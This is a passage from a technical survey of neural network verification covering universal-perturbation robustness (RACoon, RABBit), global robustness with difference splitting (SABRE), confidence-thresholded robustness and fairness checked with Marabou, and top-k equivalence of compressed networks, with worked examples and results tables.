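The corresponding guarantee for a batch of *k* images is on how many the network will classify correctly when the worst single perturbation is applied to all of them. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, call the share classified correctly the worst-case accuracy against a universal attack. They also consider a network that reads a string of binary digits from one image per digit, where a faulty scanner distorts all the images in the same way. The guarantee is then an upper limit on the number of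 misread digits, which is the Hamming distance between the original string and the one the network reads.

Local robustness certificates give a valid but pessimistic lower bound. If a verifier certifies 12 of 20 images separately, the network will classify at least 12 correctly under any common perturbation. But the other 8 may each have an adversarial perturbation even if no single perturbation works for all 8. A verifier that examines the images separately cannot detect this, even if it is complete for each image.

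Take two images and a perturbation of a single coordinate by an amount *d* between −1 and 1. The margins by which the right label leads are

*m*₁ = ReLU(*d*) − 0.1 and *m*₂ = 0.3 − *d*.

The network misclassifies the first image when *d* is below 0.1 and the second when *d* is above 0.3, so it is not robust on either. But it classifies at least one of them correctly for every *d*, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%.

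To prove this, a verifier must show that, at every *d*, at least one of *m*₁ and *m*₂ is positive. This is a disjunction, as in group containment, and a weighted average works here too. If some fixed weighted average of the two margins is positive at every *d*, at least one of them must be positive there.

The proof depends on how the verifier approximates the ReLU. From below, it can use any line α*d* with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the first image alone, the best slope is 0, because it guarantees a margin of at least −0.1, whereas a slope of 1 guarantees only −1.1. With a slope of 0, however, no weights make the average positive at *d* = 1, where the bounds are −0.1 and −0.7. With a slope of 1, the equal-weight average is

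½(*d* − 0.1) + ½(0.3 − *d*) = 0.1,

which proves the result. The slope that is best for one image spoils the proof for the pair.

### How RACoon chooses the bounds together

RACoon, the verifier that Banerjee and Singh built, adjusts the slopes for all the images in a set together with the weights, by gradient descent. For given slopes, each margin is at least a linear function of the common perturbation. If image *i* has the weight λ*ᵢ*, the lower bound *aᵢ* when there is no perturbation and the coefficients *Lᵢⱼ* for the input coordinates *j*, the worst weighted average is

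the sum over *i* of λ*ᵢaᵢ* − ε × the sum over *j* of |the sum over *i* of λ*ᵢLᵢⱼ*|.

The images share one perturbation, so their coefficients can cancel inside the absolute value, as they did in the example. As with group containment, any slopes and weights that give a positive result prove the property. With fixed linear bounds, such weights exist exactly when the bounds rule out a common perturbation.

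A batch of 20 images has more than a million subsets, which is too many to check. RACoon first sets aside the images that an ordinary verifier can certify. From the rest, it selects at most about ten that came closest to passing and tunes bounds for small subsets of these. A mixed integer program then combines all the bounds and computes the worst-case number of errors. It uses yes-or-no variables only for the outputs, about 200 for 20 images and ten classes. An exact encoding might need one for each ReLU in each run.

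Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with separate verification and with an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues, which links the inputs but relaxes each run separately. They averaged the results over ten batches, each with 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for some of their 14 networks. IBP is a training method that uses interval bounds to make a network easier to certify.

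| Dataset and training | ε | Separate | Inputs linked | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, IBP, small network | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBP, small network | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, IBP, medium network | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

The gains over the earlier method ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points and were largest for networks trained with IBP. In the best result for 20-digit strings, the limit on possible errors fell from 11 to 3, again with an IBP network. For a conventionally trained network, it fell only from 18 to 16, which is of little use for reading the string. RACoon took at most 12 seconds per batch in these tests.

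All of these figures are lower bounds on accuracy or upper bounds on errors, so a guaranteed accuracy of 39% doesn't mean that an attacker can cause errors on the other 61% of the images. RACoon is incomplete, and Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that it doesn't scale to networks for large datasets such as ImageNet. The guarantee also covers only the chosen batch, although Zeng and colleagues showed how to use randomly selected batches to estimate accuracy on all inputs.

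Banerjee and Singh suggested adding branch and bound. Later in 2024, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh published RABBit, which does this for universal perturbations. RABBit splits on a ReLU in one of the runs.

### Splitting on the differences

Fukuda and colleagues argue that splitting a ReLU in a single run is often the wrong choice for global robustness, because the property depends on differences between runs. Their verifier, SABRE, splits on whether Δ*x* is positive or negative. For Δ*x* ≥ 0, the difference between the ReLU's outputs lies between 0 and Δ*x*, so SABRE can replace RaVeN's two sloping lines with tighter ones. In their tiny example network, splitting one ReLU in a single run left the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference at the same ReLU narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

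SABRE estimates which split will tighten the final bound most, using the dual of the linear program that computes the bounds. The estimate takes little computation because the tool already has all the values it needs.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They ran RaVeN first and used branch and bound only on the problems it didn't solve. RABBit doesn't handle global robustness, so they wrote a version of branch and bound with a splitting strategy similar to RABBit's. The last two columns show how many additional problems each method solved.

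| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | Splitting single runs | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +12 | +67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +23 | +54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +6 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +23 |
| German traffic signs | 117 | 9 | +24 | +33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | +93 | +204 |

SABRE more than doubled the gain from splitting single runs. The choice of difference also mattered, since a version that chose at random solved only 116 additional problems. Still, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 39% of the problems (319), and the largest network had fewer than 10,000 neurons.

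On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than splitting single runs, apparently because of the distance between the inputs. When the inputs could differ by only 1/256 per coordinate, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and the other method solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the other method solved 4. If two inputs are very close together, the bounds on their difference are already narrow, so splitting them gains little. Most of the remaining error comes from not knowing whether each ReLU is active. Fukuda and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 network had many more undecided ReLUs than the similar networks for MNIST and traffic signs.

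SABRE is also incomplete, however long it runs. Suppose it splits on the sign of the difference in *t* in the network that computes ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*). This fixes the sign of the difference at both ReLUs, so there is nothing left to split. But if *t* is 0.2 larger in one run than in the other, SABRE's bounds still allow the first ReLU's output to be 0.2 higher and the second's to be 0.2 lower, which gives 0.4. Splitting on the sign of *t* in each run would prove the true limit of 0.2, because every ReLU would then be linear. Fukuda and colleagues chose to split only on differences because hard problems usually have more differences than the tool can process in the time available. They leave combining the two types of split for future work.

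The image experiments are also "global" only in a limited sense. For ACAS Xu, the region Ω comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark, but for the image networks it is a small box around one picture. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each coordinate can move by between 2/256 and 12/256 from that picture, and the two inputs can differ by between 1/256 and 3/256. The proofs compare pairs without a fixed reference input, but they don't apply to pictures outside the box.

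### A classifier has to change its label somewhere

Limiting how much a score can change makes sense for a controller. For a classifier, the natural requirement is that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label, but this rules out decision boundaries, because some inputs on opposite sides of a boundary are that close.

Earlier researchers avoided this problem by comparing only inputs with the same values for categorical attributes, such as type of employment. Athavale and colleagues object that this doesn't allow the label to change with a continuous attribute, such as income. The restriction can also miss real violations, because it never compares inputs in different categories. GloRo networks allow the label to change by rejecting the inputs near each boundary.

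Athavale and colleagues instead allow the label to change where the network is unsure. They define a network's confidence as the highest probability in its softmax output. For a threshold κ, they require that

for every *x* and *x′* within ε of each other, if the confidence at *x* is above κ, then *x* and *x′* receive the same label.

The property applies if the network's confidence is above the threshold for at least one of the two inputs. Two nearby inputs may get different classes if the network is unsure about both, but a small change to an application must not turn a confident "creditworthy" into "not creditworthy", however unsure the network is about the changed application.

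The same form covers fairness when *x* and *x′* describe people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but are otherwise similar. The network must treat them alike whenever it is confident about one of them.

### Proving consistency above a threshold

Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and use Marabou to search for a confident input with a neighbour that has a different label. Marabou can't process the softmax, so they approximate it. The probability of a class depends mainly on its lead over the strongest rival. If the other *n* − 1 classes all have the same score, they reduce the probability as much as a single rival whose score is higher by log(*n* − 1). The true probability therefore lies between

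1/(1 + exp(−lead + log(*n* − 1))) and 1/(1 + exp(−lead)).

Short straight segments then approximate these curves. The printed formula for the lower bound has the wrong sign before the logarithm, but the proof of the error limit uses the correct one.

Apart from the small error of the segments, the gap between the two curves is at most (*n* − 2)/(√(*n* − 1) + 1)². This is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a network for confidence above κ, Marabou has to prove the property for approximate confidence above κ minus this error. The soundness theorem also assumes that the approximate confidence is above one half, so κ must be at least about 0.83 for five classes. For ten classes the error is 0.5, so κ would have to be at least 1, which no confidence can exceed. This explains why Athavale and colleagues limit their method to between two and five outputs.

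Global robustness of the scores offers a way around the softmax. Suppose that a verifier has proved that no score changes by more than δ between inputs within ε of each other. A lead can then shrink by at most 2δ. If the confidence at *x* is above κ, every rival has a probability below 1 − κ, so the lead is greater than log(κ/(1 − κ)). The label is therefore the same at *x′* whenever

κ ≥ 1/(1 + exp(−2δ)).

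With δ = 0.5, this gives a threshold of 0.73 for any number of classes. The proof covers every output, so a tool like SABRE would have to bound each one, and the resulting threshold may be higher than necessary.

### What the confidence experiments measured

The four networks that Athavale and colleagues tested have at most 50 neurons and process tables of personal data. On German Credit, which classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks, Marabou found violations for thresholds below 0.7. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest threshold with a proof, which was 0.75 to the nearest 0.05. Above this threshold, the label was stable even for large differences between the inputs.

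The Adult network, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the Law School network, which predicts who passes the bar exam, appeared to do better. Athavale and colleagues report proofs for all confidence values above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less. But these networks have only two classes, so every prediction has a confidence above 0.5 unless the scores tie exactly. If the label is stable for all these predictions, it can hardly ever change with a continuous attribute, by the same argument that rules out decision boundaries. The networks' predictions may therefore depend little on these attributes. Their accuracies of 77% and 94% don't rule this out, because one outcome is much more common than the other in both datasets.

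The fairness test on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants and whether they reoffend, was more informative. Marabou tested a network with three outputs and found two people with different ethnicities and different predicted risks, even at a confidence threshold of 0.99. When the researchers ran the network on this counterexample, its actual confidence was only 0.969, because Marabou's check relied on a softmax approximation. At a threshold of 0.999, Marabou took almost three hours to prove that no violation exists. This guarantee protects only people whose predictions have a confidence above 0.999. The network is unfair for some predictions with a confidence of 0.969, and its fairness between these two values remains an open question.

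A network whose confidence never exceeds κ also satisfies the property trivially, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. It need not be less accurate, because dividing all the scores by two lowers the confidence without changing any label. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the confidence matches how often the network is right, and anyone publishing a proof should report the share of real inputs on which confidence exceeds the threshold.

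### When a smaller network replaces the original

Companies often compress a network so that it can run on a phone, for example by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits. The compressed network may have almost the same accuracy as the original but make different errors. To rule out unexpected differences, an engineer can compare one run of each network on the same input. Fukuda and colleagues call this differential verification, to distinguish it from comparing two runs of the same network.

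Requiring both networks to assign the same label brings back the problem with decision boundaries, because compression usually shifts a boundary slightly and the networks then label every input between its old and new positions differently. In 2020, Kleine Büning and colleagues proposed a looser requirement, top-*k* equivalence. For every input in a region, the original network's top class has to be among the compressed network's top *k* classes. Setting *k* = 1 requires identical labels, while *k* = 2 allows different labels near a boundary between two classes, as long as the compressed network ranks the original's top class second. Setting *k* = 2 may not be enough where three classes meet.

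Suppose the original network scores a photograph 4.0 for bus, 3.8 for truck and 1.0 for car, and the compressed network scores it 3.7, 3.9 and 1.1. The first choice changes from bus to truck, but bus is still in the top 2. In general, if no score differs by more than η between the networks, only classes within 2η of the original's first choice can overtake it. Here η is 0.3, so truck could overtake bus but car could not. A bound of η on the score differences therefore proves top-*k* equivalence at every input where fewer than *k* other classes score within 2η of the original's first choice.

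The property can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the original network ranks three classes A, B, C and the compressed network ranks them C, A, B. The original's top class, A, is in the compressed network's top 2, but the compressed network's top class, C, is last in the original's ranking. To exclude such cases, an engineer has to prove the property in both directions.

A counterexample is an input on which some class *i* scores highest in the original network, but at least *k* other classes score at least as high as *i* in the compressed network. With ten classes, the verifier has to exclude 90 combinations of *i* and one rival for *k* = 1, and 360 combinations of *i* and two rivals for the looser property, *k* = 2. It can again use averages, because two rivals can't both score at least as high as *i* in the compressed network if their average score there is always below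 that of *i*.

Tracking the differences through the layers is also possible, but it works differently with two networks. Both receive the same input, so the differences start at zero. They then grow because the weights differ. If a layer has the weights *W* in the original and *W′* in the compressed network, and receives the values *y* and *y′*, the difference between its outputs is

*W*(*y* − *y′*) + (*W* − *W′*)*y′*,

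plus any difference between the constant terms. Storing the weights with slightly fewer digits keeps the second term small. Removing a large weight does not, and the bounds then depend on how large the values *y′* can become.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber et al., 2025) combines equivalence with confidence, so the networks have to agree only where the prediction is confident enough. This avoids the problem at decision boundaries without accepting a second choice, but like the property of Athavale and colleagues, it does not cover inputs on which the network is unsure.

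Both forms of equivalence let an engineer reuse earlier proofs about the original network. If the original is locally robust around a photograph and the two networks are top-2 equivalent throughout the same perturbation ball, the original's label is guaranteed to stay in the compressed network's top 2 everywhere in the ball, even if the compressed network's top-ranked label changes. Neither form guarantees that the compressed network is correct, since it may reproduce the original's errors.
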